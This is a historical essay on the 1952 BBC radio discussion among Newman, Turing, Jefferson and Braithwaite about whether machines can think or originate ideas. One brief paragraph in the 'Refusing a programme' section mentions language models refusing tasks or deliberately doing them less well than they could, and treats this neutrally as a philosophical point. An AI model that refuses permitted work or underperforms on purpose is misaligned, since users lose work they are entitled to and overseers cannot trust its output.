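# Max Newman and Geoffrey Jefferson on whether machines can have original ideas: the 1952 BBC discussion and the argument around it

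## Who were Newman and Jefferson, and what was the 1952 broadcast?

The BBC broadcast the radio discussion "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?" on 14 January 1952. The speakers were the mathematicians Max Newman and Alan Turing, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In *The Essential Turing*, which includes the script, Copeland (2004) calls the broadcast the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. When it aired, computers that kept their instructions in memory had existed for less than four years.

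Much of the conversation was about whether a machine could ever have an idea of its own. Jefferson had argued in public since 1949 that a machine without feelings could not equal a brain. Newman thought the question was open and wanted to settle it by seeing what machines proved able to do, above all in mathematics.

### The speakers

Newman held the Fielden chair of pure mathematics at Manchester University. His field was topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, but his link with computing began with a course on the foundations of mathematics that he gave at Cambridge. Turing attended it in 1935. One of its topics was whether a definite procedure could decide if any given statement of formal logic was valid. Decades later, Newman told an interviewer that he had described such a procedure as purely mechanical, "and I may even have said a machine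 can do it" (quoted in *Max Newman*, Communications of the ACM, 2013). Turing took up the idea, and in April 1936 he gave Newman the draft of "On Computable Numbers", the paper that introduced an idealised general-purpose computing machine. Newman helped to get it published.

In 1942 Newman joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he ran the section that attacked the Lorenz cipher of the German high command. His group worked with Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, to produce Colossus, an electronic machine that cut the time needed to break a code from weeks to hours. According to the University of Manchester's *Professor M.H.A. (Max) Newman*, the machine's existence stayed secret for thirty years. Colossus was the best evidence Newman had of what electronic machines could do, but because of the secrecy he could not mention it in the 1952 broadcast.

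Newman went to Manchester after the war intending to build a computer and try it on pure mathematics, and in 1946 he got a Royal Society grant of £20,000, with £3,000 a year for salaries. But two engineers, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, designed the machine, and Newman had little say in how it worked. The first large expense on his grant was the salary of Turing, who came to Manchester in 1948. Newman later withdrew from computing, partly because he objected to the machine's use in developing nuclear weapons.

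Jefferson (1886–1961) was the oldest of the four. He had trained in medicine at Manchester, treated head wounds in the First World War and published on gunshot injuries of the brain. In 1939 the university gave him the first chair of neurosurgery in England, as the Archives Hub's *Papers of and relating to Sir Geoffrey Jefferson* records. He became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1947. *Jefferson, Sir Geoffrey*, an obituary from the Royal College of Surgeons of England (2014), calls this a rare distinction for a man who had done no experimental research. His knowledge of the brain came from the clinic and the operating theatre. He retired in 1951, although the BBC (1952) still listed him as Manchester's professor of neurosurgery the following January. The obituary also mentions his impish wit, which appears often in the script. Jefferson had a low opinion of the idea of a thinking machine,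 but he greatly admired Turing. In 1954, after Turing's death, he wrote to Turing's mother that her son "had real genius, it shone from him".

Turing was thirty-nine at the time of the broadcast and worked in Newman's department. Braithwaite was the only speaker from outside Manchester. He lectured in moral science at Cambridge, wrote on the philosophy of science and the theory of games, and was a Fellow of King's College, as Turing was. He chaired the discussion but also argued that a machine would need something like appetites before it could learn from experience in general.

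### The Manchester machine

When the speakers referred to existing machines, they meant the Ferranti Mark 1. The engineering firm Ferranti had delivered it to Manchester University in February 1951, as the production version of a prototype that Williams and Kilburn's team had developed there. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* lists an investigation of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, among the prototype's uses in 1949 and 1950.

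The machine did arithmetic quickly. The Engineer's *the worlds first general purpose computer* quotes a 1951 press report that it could do 600 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, a day's work for a person at a desk calculator. Turing said on the air that its store held about half a million binary digits (some 60 kilobytes in present-day terms), and he proposed to count each digit as one nerve cell. Jefferson answered that the brain was thought to have 10 to 15 billion cells, so matching it would take at least 20,000 such machines, and he doubted that size was the main difference.

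The way the machine handled its instructions, not just its speed, gave some plausibility to the comparison with thinking. A programme, or routine, is a list of elementary steps, such as adding two numbers or storing the result. The machine normally carried out the lines in order, but some instructions told it to jump to another line, and it could make the jump depend on a result it had just computed. Jumps let a short list of instructions carry out a very long calculation. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports Newman's explanation of why this was useful. If 100,000 operations needed 100,000 written instructions, somebody would have to punch them all on tape and might as well do the sums by hand.

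Newman's example in 1952 was the railway timetable. To find the trains from London to Manchester, the machine takes the first train and tests whether it calls at both places. If it does, the machine prints it. Either way, the machine goes on to the next train and repeats the test until the timetable runs out. Newman called this "a dull, plodding method", but no line of the routine contains any particular answer.

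The machine also stored its instructions in the same form as its data, as a pattern on what Newman likened to a television screen, so a programme could alter its own instructions while it ran. One of the main points of dispute was whether a machine that rewrites its instructions still does only what its programmer told it to do.

### How the discussion came about

Two of the four men had been answering each other in print and on the radio for more than two years before the broadcast. The dates of these exchanges, given below, come from Copeland and from the list of broadcasts from 1946 to 1956 that Jones (2016) compiled in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*.

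- **9 June 1949:** Jefferson gives the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons. The *British Medical Journal* prints it on 25 June.
- **14 September 1949:** Jefferson gives a radio talk under the same title.
- **27 October 1949:** Turing, Newman and others discuss minds and computing machines at a philosophy seminar in Manchester.
- **October 1950:** Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" appears in the journal *Mind*, with a reply to Jefferson.
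- **5 May to 5 June 1951:** The BBC broadcasts five talks on automatic calculating machines. Newman speaks on 8 May and Turing on 15 May.
- **10 January 1952:** The four speakers record their discussion in London.
- **14 and 23 January 1952:** The BBC broadcasts the discussion and repeats it.

The BBC producer Archibald Clow met Turing in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and advised against putting him on the air, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Christopher Holme, who was more senior at the BBC, ignored the advice. Turing's talk in May 1951 went well, and he was then invited to join the discussion.

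The discussion went out on the Third Programme at 9.35 on a Monday evening and lasted nearly 45 minutes. The BBC had set up the station in 1946 for serious music, literature and talk. It broadcast only in the evenings and kept no regular slots, since the BBC wanted people to choose a programme, listen to it properly and then switch off. About one per cent of the radio audience was listening to the station at any time, and many parts of the country could barely receive the signal. Even so, the BBC put the audience at roughly 100,000. Academics and artists were over-represented among the station's listeners, but a 1949 survey classed 35 per cent of listeners as working class, on a rather wide definition.

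The BBC also polled listeners, and 54 per cent of them gave the discussion an A or A+. One called it "a pure gem". Another was sad to hear learned men waste 45 minutes in this way, and several complained that nobody had defined thinking.

### The script

No recording of the discussion is known to survive. One did exist, because the BBC (1952) announced the repeat on 23 January as "the recorded broadcast of Jan. 14". Proudfoot looked for audio of Turing's broadcasts, found none and had actors read the words. The British Library (2014) knows of no recording of Turing's voice.

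The discussion survives only on paper. King's College, Cambridge, holds two copies of an undated typescript among Turing's papers, in the file that the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/6* describes. Copeland published the text in 1999 and again in *The Essential Turing*. He points out that it carries the note "Not checked in Talks Department with 'as broadcast' script", so nobody at the BBC had compared it with what the speakers said.

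The note matters because the speakers did change their words. They read from prepared text, as was normal at the time, and Proudfoot found that all four had departed from the original script before the broadcast, Turing most of all. The final version is at the BBC Written Archives Centre. Turing's largest change was to a passage on how people learn by analogy. Proudfoot quotes him there as saying that an analogy can "ring the bell" in the brain, but those words are not in the corresponding passage that Copeland prints. The published script is therefore good evidence of what each man was prepared to say in public, but weaker evidence of his exact words. Even Newman's "Oh!" at Jefferson's suggestion that machines are infallible was probably scripted rather than spontaneous.

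### The imitation test in its 1952 form

Braithwaite began by asking for an account of thinking. Turing declined to define it and proposed a test in which a machine in a distant room tries to pass for a man. The members of a jury, who must not be experts on machines, question it and receive typed answers, so that looks and voice play no part. They may ask anything, or simply challenge the machine as a barrister would a witness. The machine may use tricks such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Each jury must judge a number of times, and sometimes it is dealing with a man. Without that rule, Turing said, jurors could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury.

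Turing suggested calling machines that passed the test "Grade A". He said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but that it was close enough for that evening's discussion.

In Turing's 1950 *Mind* paper, by contrast, a single interrogator questions a machine and a human being side by side, knowing that one of them is a machine, and has to say which. Copeland prefers the 1950 version because a juror who meets one contestant at a time and is determined not to be fooled can call everyone a machine. Such suspicion gives neither side an advantage when the judge must choose between two contestants. He cites a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000 in which judges mistook human beings for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human being.

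Newman said he would like to attend the test and make up some of the questions himself. He suggested it must be a long way off if the machine was to stand any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

That puts success no earlier than 2052, whereas in 1950 Turing had written of about fifty years. But the 1950 forecast was for something different. It said that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions, so the machine had to fool the interrogator only three times in ten. Copeland reads the 1952 figure as a forecast of a more substantial success, and Proudfoot treats it as a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000.

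Turing's radio talk of May 1951 complicates this. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man was answering. He mentioned neither a five-minute limit nor a 70 per cent threshold. Newman's condition that no question be barred may have made the difference eight months later, or Turing may have become more cautious, but the script doesn't settle which.

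### The course of the conversation

After the test, Newman described what existing machines could do, and Jefferson asked whether they could get better with practice. They discussed learning and teaching, and then Newman raised the harder problem of how a machine could arrive at a new mathematical concept. Turing offered some guesses about random combination and analogy. The talk moved on to the number of cells in the brain, and Jefferson brought in hunger, fatigue, worry and dislike, which he thought every real thinker experienced but no machine did. Newman complained that they were spending too much time on hypothetical machines of the future. Near the end, Braithwaite asked him for the task closest to plain computing that present machines perhaps could not do, and Newman named solving mathematical problems for which no method is known. Jefferson ended the discussion by saying that machines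 were fast, but "that old slow coach, man, is the one with the ideas".

Sara Turing, the mathematician's mother, gave her impression of the evening in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of the centenary edition of her biography of him. She wrote that her son vigorously maintained that the machines could be said to think, "with some mild support from Professor Newman", and bore the brunt of the objections, particularly Jefferson's. Copeland describes Turing and Newman turning aside Jefferson's "pot shots" together, which makes them sound more like a team than they were. Sara Turing's word "mild" seems about right. Newman did defend the machines when Jefferson underrated them, but he also warned Turing that a routine that needs thousands of millions of years solves nothing, and that counting on future engineers to make such a run instantaneous was "science fiction".

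## Must a machine have feelings before it can think?

Most of Jefferson's objections in the 1952 broadcast go back to his Lister Oration of June 1949, in which he said he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it wrote poetry or music because of emotions it had felt. Turing called this the argument from consciousness and answered it in his 1950 *Mind* paper. He replied well to part of it, but weakly to the requirement that the emotions cause the writing or composing.

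### The Lister Oration

Two events of the previous year had prompted the lecture. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published *Cybernetics*, which likened the logic of computing machines to human logic, and the prototype of the Manchester machine had started work at Jefferson's own university. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes Jefferson's thanks to Freddie Williams and to Wiener's "entertaining book" for what he knew of the subject. Jefferson felt that people were "being pushed, gently not roughly pushed" towards seeing a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system. He admitted that most of the machines' builders claimed only an analogy, and that Williams did not claim even that. He worried more that less well-informed people might go to "great lengths of fantasy".

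Some of his argument was physiological. A nerve impulse is electrochemical, and Jefferson thought this ruled out any close comparison with electronic storage. Nor could nerves alone explain behaviour, since hormones act on them and emotion colours thought. He took as an example the robot "tortoise" of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Jefferson granted that such a toy might seem to dislike cold and bright light and to take fright at loud noises, and that a good demonstrator could persuade credulous people that it was a real tortoise. Another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", in the words that Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*

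Jefferson also drew on Descartes, who had argued in 1637 that conversation would expose a machine however well it imitated human behaviour. Jefferson thought speech was what most clearly separated people from even the highest animals. He therefore required a machine to create concepts and find words for them, not just use words.

In the best-known passage, Jefferson conceded that a machine might solve problems in logic, since he thought logic and mathematics were much the same thing. But he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine produced a sonnet or concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. It would also have to know that it had written the work. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, or grief when its valves (the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers) fused. It could not, he said,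 be warmed by flattery, charmed by sex, made miserable by its mistakes, or angry or depressed when it did not get its way. Engineers could make a machine signal such feelings artificially, but Jefferson dismissed that as "an easy contrivance".

Jefferson also objected to the vocabulary: "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." He feared the idea's consequences too, believing that the notion of "thinking like machines" suited political dogmas hostile to human happiness and weakened religious beliefs that had supported good conduct. Such consequences may be a reason to dislike the idea, but they don't affect whether it is true. In his 1950 paper, Turing separately addressed people who hope machines cannot think because they dread the consequences. He thought they needed consolation more than refutation.

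### A sonnet for another machine

*The Times* reported the lecture the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply. Newman, who ran the laboratory, was flying back from Belfast, so the reporter interviewed Turing by telephone. Turing said it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities, but he did not see why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He would not draw the line even at sonnets, though he thought the comparison slightly unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another ...".

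The popular papers then pursued the story. Newman's wife, Lyn Irvine, wrote to a friend that they had had a wretched weekend of telephone calls. She said that when Newman asked one reporter what he wanted, the reporter answered, "Only to photograph your brain". Newman wrote to *The Times* to calm things down. The *British Medical Journal*, in an editorial published with the lecture, supposed that Turing had not meant his remark to be taken too seriously.

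It was a joke, but it raises a fair question about who should judge a machine's verse. If a machine had feelings, they might be unlike ours, and human readers might then be poor critics of what it wrote. The joke does not help show that a machine could have feelings.

Jefferson still remembered the remark in 1960, when he wrote a postscript to his lecture. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* quotes him as calling the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions" and the first paper by a neurologist faced with the new machines. Turing, he wrote, had "believed passionately" that computing machines had nearly solved the problem of mind and brain. Jefferson remembered Turing saying that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy.

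Jefferson's account differs a little from the newspaper report. In 1949 Turing had said that a machine would be the better reader of such a sonnet, but he had not suggested that people would fail to understand it, and he had spoken of a timescale of years. Jefferson may have been remembering a later conversation. But his summary of Turing's general view is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, in which Turing wrote that there was still a mystery about consciousness.

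### Turing's answer of 1950

Turing met the objection again at the Manchester philosophy seminar in October 1949. Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy, suggested that the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. According to the minutes that Gonçalves quotes, Turing replied with the example of adding up figures on a blackboard. A person can work consciously towards the answer or follow a habitual routine, and in both cases is unaware of what the nerves are doing. Turing wanted to distinguish the method a person uses from the underlying mechanism, and he thought a machine could also act according to two different sets of rules. That might give a machine some control over its own methods, but it would not make the machine feel grief or pleasure.

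Gonçalves thinks that Turing and Jefferson argued about this that December, on a night when Turing came to Jefferson's house after a second meeting and cycled home after midnight in the rain. Turing certainly read the lecture. His copy has heavy pencil marks against two passages, the demand for a sonnet and the account of Descartes, and both passages influenced the paper he was then writing.

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes the demand at length but leaves out the concession about logic that came just before it. He first considers the objection in its most extreme form, that nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being the machine and feeling the thoughts. By the same rule, nobody can be sure that another man thinks without being that man, which is solipsism. Turing allows that this might be the most logical view, but says it makes conversation difficult, because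 A will believe that only A thinks and B that only B does. People avoid the quarrel, he writes, by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing was sure that Jefferson was not a solipsist, and so expected him to accept the imitation test. He pointed out that examiners already use something like it when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine in this way about its sonnet, which opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that the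 phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

Turing took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He did not think Jefferson would use that phrase for a machine that could keep up answers like these. He ended by conceding that there is something of a paradox in any attempt to say where consciousness is located, but he did not think such mysteries had to be solved before he could answer the question in his paper.

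Turing returned to the objection in his next section, on things people say no machine will ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He wrote that many of these claims are disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. Explaining how a machine could do one of these things does not impress the critic, because any mechanical method seems "rather base". He gave Jefferson's aside about artificial signalling as an example.

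Gonçalves thinks that Jefferson's tortoise also influenced the design of Turing's test. Turing introduced the test in 1950 with a game in which a man tries to pass as a woman, and Gonçalves reads this as a reply to Jefferson's claim that sex hormones produce behaviour no machine could match. If a player can learn to give the right answers, the hormones are not needed. This reading is attractive but has little direct evidence. Turing never mentions the tortoise, and the passage about hormones is not one of the two heavily marked passages in his copy of the lecture.

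### Does the answer meet Jefferson's "because"?

Wolfe Mays, a young philosophy lecturer at Manchester who had been at the October seminar, first rejected Turing's charge of solipsism against Jefferson in *Can Machines Think?*, a 1952 article in the journal *Philosophy*. He argued that Jefferson could hold that people know their own feelings directly and still allow that they know other people's minds indirectly. Jefferson therefore did not have to accept either solipsism or the imitation test, the two options Turing had offered him.

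It seems consistent for Jefferson to believe that other people have minds while doubting that a machine does. As a neurosurgeon, he had more evidence than his patients' conversation, because he had seen that their brains were of the same kind as his own. With a computer that talked equally well, he would have only the conversation to go on.

Mays then turned to the word "because" in Jefferson's sentence. He took Jefferson to mean that, in creative people, felt thoughts and emotions cause the poetry. But the existence of a sonnet does not show that feelings caused it, since a bank of relays or monkeys at typewriters could also have produced it. Mays therefore thought Turing's oral examination was irrelevant, because Jefferson could still refuse to call the performance thinking if feelings had not produced it.

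The monkeys are a poor comparison, though, because they might type a sonnet by accident but would not then answer an examiner's questions about it. A long oral examination gives good reason to rule out both a recording and the "chance fall of symbols" that Jefferson had contrasted with feeling. It also helps show whether the machine knows what it has written, as Jefferson demanded, at least if knowing a poem means being able to explain and defend it. But it doesn't show that the machine has feelings, because a machine could learn from books why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and answer as Turing imagined, without ever having felt cold.

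Jefferson's position also had a gap, because he did not explain how anyone could find out whether a machine had written its sonnet because of an emotion, and he had already discounted any outward sign of emotion as something an engineer could fake. Even if poetry has to come from feeling, other kinds of thinking may not, and Jefferson himself had allowed that a machine might do logic. Mays extended the demand to mathematical theorems, but Jefferson's concession about logic suggests that he would not have gone so far in 1949. Jefferson was also setting a standard for agreeing that "machine equals brain", which is much stricter than a standard for agreeing that a machine thinks.

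Mays's case against thinking machines rested partly on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which contrasts a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. By that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, so no experiment could show that a machine thinks. He was more useful in explaining why Turing and Jefferson kept misunderstanding each other. Turing defined thinking by what an observer can record, while Jefferson, like most people, included private experience in the word's meaning.

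### Emotion and appetite in 1952

In the broadcast, Jefferson talked about the body and did not repeat his demand for a sonnet. In the script, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* by Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues (1952), he called man "essentially a chemical machine", at the mercy of hunger, fatigue and sexual urges. The brain also controls many of the body's chemical processes, he said, and a computer has none of these demands. It is never tired, cold or happy, and it shows no delight at doing something for the first time. He said it has no environment either, whereas a man's surroundings punch him and he punches back. A man must also earn a living and pay his taxes, and Jefferson thought such worries were not minor factors in thinking.

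But nearly all of Jefferson's examples show emotion getting in the way of thought. He said that worry interferes with good thinking, especially creative thinking, and that a person who is upset enough becomes confused and cannot find the answers. He called the machine's freedom from distracting thoughts "quite inhuman". This is good evidence that people and computers work differently, but not that thought depends on emotion. A listener could have concluded that a machine would think better without worries such as paying taxes.

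Braithwaite had a better argument for emotion, based on learning. He said engineers could easily build a machine that adjusted to one feature of its surroundings, but people and animals can adjust to almost any feature. They attend to whatever interests them at the time, and their interests depend on appetites, desires and instincts. A machine would therefore seem to need something like a set of appetites to learn from experience in general.

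A machine might also need something like emotions. Braithwaite said that many psychologists believed emotions activate higher levels of mental activity when the lower levels cannot cope. People do not feel afraid of a danger they can avoid more or less automatically, so fear is a sign that the situation calls for conscious thought. He imagined an "emotional apparatus" that would switch the machine over to a different part of itself when its surroundings fell too far short of what its appetites required. He thought a machine in a hostile environment might have to be allowed to go to bed with a neurosis, which would protect it much as a fuse protects a machine from too strong a current.

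This explains how emotion could contribute to thinking, which Jefferson had not done. But Braithwaite describes the apparatus entirely by what it does. An engineer could build it without knowing whether the machine felt anything, and Jefferson could still have called the result artificial signalling. Braithwaite later set feeling aside, saying that looking at a picture involves both thinking and feeling, but that the discussion was only about the thinking. When Newman reminded him of what he had said about appetites, he answered that a machine might well need them to learn from experience, but that the question that evening was whether it could learn at all.

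Turing did not plan to teach a machine to throw "temperamental scenes". He expected some similar effects to appear anyway as a by-product of genuine teaching, and thought teachers would be more interested in curbing them than encouraging them. He thought these effects would differ from human moods but be recognisable as variations on them, so a machine in the imitation test would have to do "quite a bit of acting" to hide the difference.

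Newman didn't think a machine needed feelings before it could think. He said that existing machines had "rather restricted appetites" and couldn't blush, but that it was hard enough to discover how near they could get to thinking in their present state. He believed everyone would agree that a machine had begun to think if it could imitate a mathematician's sudden idea, "even though it didn't have appetites or worry about the income tax". At the end, Jefferson came some way towards Newman's view, with a concession he would hardly have made in 1949. He said that no electronic machine could be assumed to be a replica of part of a brain, even though the result of its actions "has to be conceded as thought".

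### Refusing a programme

The exchange closest to the old argument about the sonnet was about whether a machine could reject a programme. Jefferson said that most people react to a new idea by rejecting it, often with horror. He could not see how a machine could tell Newman or Turing that it disliked the programme they had just put into it and would have nothing to do with it.

Newman could easily have written a routine that printed those words, but he saw that Jefferson would think it "a rather childish trick". He compared it to the passages in the Bible that had worried him as a boy, in which people do something so that a prophecy may be fulfilled. This had always seemed unfair to him. He told Jefferson, "But yet it's hard to pin down what you want."

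Jefferson replied that he wanted the machine to reject the problem "because it offends it in some way". He added that people's dislikes come from their personal histories and probably from heredity, and that machines have no genes or pedigrees. Then he dropped the subject, saying he did not want to score debating points. He had again asked for a particular cause without saying how anyone would recognise it. Newman had handled the demand more carefully than Turing did in 1950, because he admitted that the right words would not satisfy Jefferson and asked what would. Turing's remark about by-products offers part of an answer, since a machine's refusal to work would at least not be a trick if nobody had programmed it.

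Language models now sometimes refuse a task, or do it less well than they could, although nobody programmed them to. Newman's complaint does not apply to this behaviour, because it is not a trick to satisfy a questioner. Jefferson would still have asked whether the work offended the model, and neither a refusal nor poor work shows that it felt anything.

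## Can a machine originate anything its programmers did not put into it?

Ada Lovelace's objection to thinking machines dates from 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". Three of the five speakers in the BBC's 1951 series on calculating machines discussed this remark, which Turing called Lady Lovelace's dictum, and each reached a different verdict.

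### Three verdicts on the dictum

Douglas Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, opened the series on 5 May and accepted the dictum. He granted that a programme that changes its own instructions can make many of the choices a person makes when calculating with pencil and paper. But he warned listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking for itself, because a programmer had worked out all those changes in detail and the machine carried them out "literally and blindly", in the words Jones quotes. He took the same view even of games such as chess, although he thought playing them would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking.

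Newman spoke three days later and said that the dictum "needs to be received with some reserve". He said it was not difficult to write a programme of moderate length whose operations form a network so complex that even its author cannot predict the course of the calculation. He added that perhaps nobody could start from the results and find a routine that would produce them. If so, a machine could do something that nobody had known how to order it to do. Newman stopped there, saying that the end of a talk was no place for such controversial topics.

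Earlier in the same talk, Newman had warned against reading too much into the machine. His example was an instruction to go on to the next line if line 27 of the store holds zero, and otherwise to jump to instruction 12. Programmers say that the machine "chooses" between the two and "obeys" the instruction. Newman said it obeys in exactly the sense that a train obeys the points at a junction, going to Crewe or to Macclesfield depending on how they are set.

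Jones finds the comparison potentially misleading, since people know where a train will go, whereas Newman went on to say that a programmer may not know where a calculation will go. But Newman could consistently hold both that the machine makes no choices and that its programmer may not know what it will do. A train chooses nothing, because the points settle its route at every junction. In a computer, the calculation's own earlier results set the points. Whether line 27 holds zero may depend on thousands of earlier sums, and the only way to find out may be to do them.

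Turing's talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on 15 May. He noted that Lovelace did not write that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order, though the rest of the passage tempts readers to add the word. He thought her dictum described very well how people actually used computers. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, like a military operation, and the less doubt there was about the outcome, the more pleased he was. But Turing thought people could use the machines differently. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he argued that we need not know what our orders will lead to. In the same way, a gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a programme did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that "the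 machine had originated something".

This refutes the idea that programmers must foresee every result, but surprise alone is a poor sign of originality. Few programmers could foresee the thousandth digit of a square root, and a programming error can also produce unexpected results. Turing's word "interesting" rules out most such cases, though he did not explain who should judge. His criterion also makes a machine less original if its programmer is patient enough to work out more in advance. He had a stronger case when he refused to treat a result as the programmer's because it was "implicit in the programme", since a theorem is implicit in its axioms and mathematicians still credit the person who proves it.

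### The chess problem

In the 1952 discussion Jefferson asked whether a machine could get better with practice, and Newman answered with a routine for a two-move chess problem, in which White has a first move that forces checkmate on the second, whatever Black replies. The machine picks a white move at random, using a device that the Manchester machine had for the purpose, and works through all the consequences. If the move does not force mate, the machine prints something like "P-Q3, wrong move" and stops. If the move does force mate, the machine prints the solution, say B-Q5, and replaces the instruction to pick a random move with "Try B-Q5". From then on it gives the right answer as soon as anyone starts it.

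Suppose White has thirty legal moves and only one of them works. Newman does not describe the machine as ruling out moves that have failed, so each start has a one in thirty chance of success. The machine will need thirty starts on average to find the right move, and will play it every time after that.

Newman stressed that the routine's programmer did not need to know the solution. The programmer had supplied the rules of chess, the test for mate and the order to overwrite the instruction, and the machine had found the solution, B-Q5. Hartree could still have replied, correctly, that the programmer thought out the overwriting in detail. The routine counts against the dictum only if knowing how to order something means knowing the answer as well as a way to look for it.

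When Newman said that this could fairly be called learning, Jefferson replied, "Yes, I suppose it is." But he added that people also carry what they have learnt over to other problems, "seeing relevances and relationships". Newman's routine cannot do this, and would have to guess again if given a new position.

Jefferson also thought that human learning needed much more help from teachers than machine learning did. Mathematicians put a programme into the machine and left it alone, he said, whereas teachers left a pupil alone only at examinations. Turing replied that teaching a machine would take just as much intervention. He had tried to teach one a simple operation, and it learnt so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal before he got any results. "But who was learning, you or the machine?" Jefferson asked. Turing answered, "Well, I suppose we both were."

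A teacher who keeps adjusting a machine until it performs a task may learn a lot about adjusting machines, while the machine learns only that task. Turing suggested a way to tell whether the machine was learning more than that. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which each thing the machine learnt would make the next one easier, until it started doing things its teacher had planned to teach it but had not yet taught. He had no such result to report in 1952, but he said that an intelligent human mind does this, and that a machine that did not do it lacked something.

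### Mosaics and nerve cells

Part of the resistance to machine originality came from knowing what computers do at each step. Turing said that if he explained in more detail how a machine might spot an analogy, his listeners would probably agree that a machine could do it but refuse to call it thinking. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". He was tempted to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand". By that definition, a thinking machine would be one that did interesting things without our really understanding how.

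Jefferson thought this was about how little anyone knew of the brain's wiring. Turing said that was not what he meant. Engineers knew the wiring of the Manchester machine, he said, and it still sometimes did "something rather weird" that nobody had expected. In principle someone could have predicted it, but that was usually too much trouble, and anyone who predicted everything a computer would do might as well do without the computer.

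Newman supported him by comparing computers to mosaics. He said people are disappointed to learn that the big machines just add and multiply and use the results to decide what to add and multiply next. A visitor to the ancient churches of Ravenna sees beautiful pictures on the walls, but through binoculars they turn out to be "a lot of little coloured stones" set in cement. A computer builds elaborate processes out of a few simple operations in the same way, and Newman thought it was not obvious where the limit was on the patterns of thought these processes could imitate.

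The comparison shows that simple parts do not rule out a complex whole, which is all Newman needed to keep the question open. It is less useful against Lovelace, because the stones at Ravenna follow an artist's design. The chess routine is a better answer to her, since its programmer had no particular move in mind.

Braithwaite then asked how many stones there were in Newman's mosaic. This led Jefferson to estimate that the brain has at least 10,000,000,000 cells, as many as the digits in 20,000 Manchester machines with 500,000 digits each. He thought that even a machine that size would have "too much logic" and would not produce anything really like human thought, and that engineers would have to design many of its parts quite differently to make them more flexible.

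Turing insisted that size was what mattered, meaning how much information the machine could store. He said that if any machine could do a task, your first computer could do it too, given enough storage. As he had explained in his 1951 talk, a computer imitates another calculating machine by running a programme that works out what that machine would print, then printing the same thing. Imitating a more complicated machine takes a longer programme and more storage, but no new kinds of parts.

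Jefferson may have meant that logical parts can produce only logical behaviour. Newman had already answered that objection by pointing out that straight-edged stones can make a round halo. But Jefferson may have meant that no calculation can reproduce what a brain does, and extra storage would not meet that objection. In 1951 Turing had listed as an assumption that a calculation could predict a brain's behaviour, and noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made this impossible even in theory.

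Turing had also been more careful in 1951 about what storage could achieve. He guessed that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester one, but did not show how he reached that figure. He compared programming such a machine to writing about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write. Jefferson's ten thousand million digits come to 1.25 gigabytes, and even a cheap phone now holds many times that. Reaching that capacity did not make phones think, so getting enough storage was easier than knowing what to program.

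### What Newman hoped for in 1949

Turing had talked to Newman about machines that their makers would not understand well before the broadcasts. In a letter of 24 June 1949, Newman's wife, Lyn Irvine, described the two men chatting quietly about the machine in the garden. The talk sometimes made her feel "very queer & uncomfortable". She heard Turing say that at some later stage "we shan't understand how it does it, we'll have lost track", a prospect she found most disturbing. She wrote that Newman hoped to teach the machine to see a joke, and that it would probably learn chess in the autumn. Newman was to play the first game and had bet that he would win.

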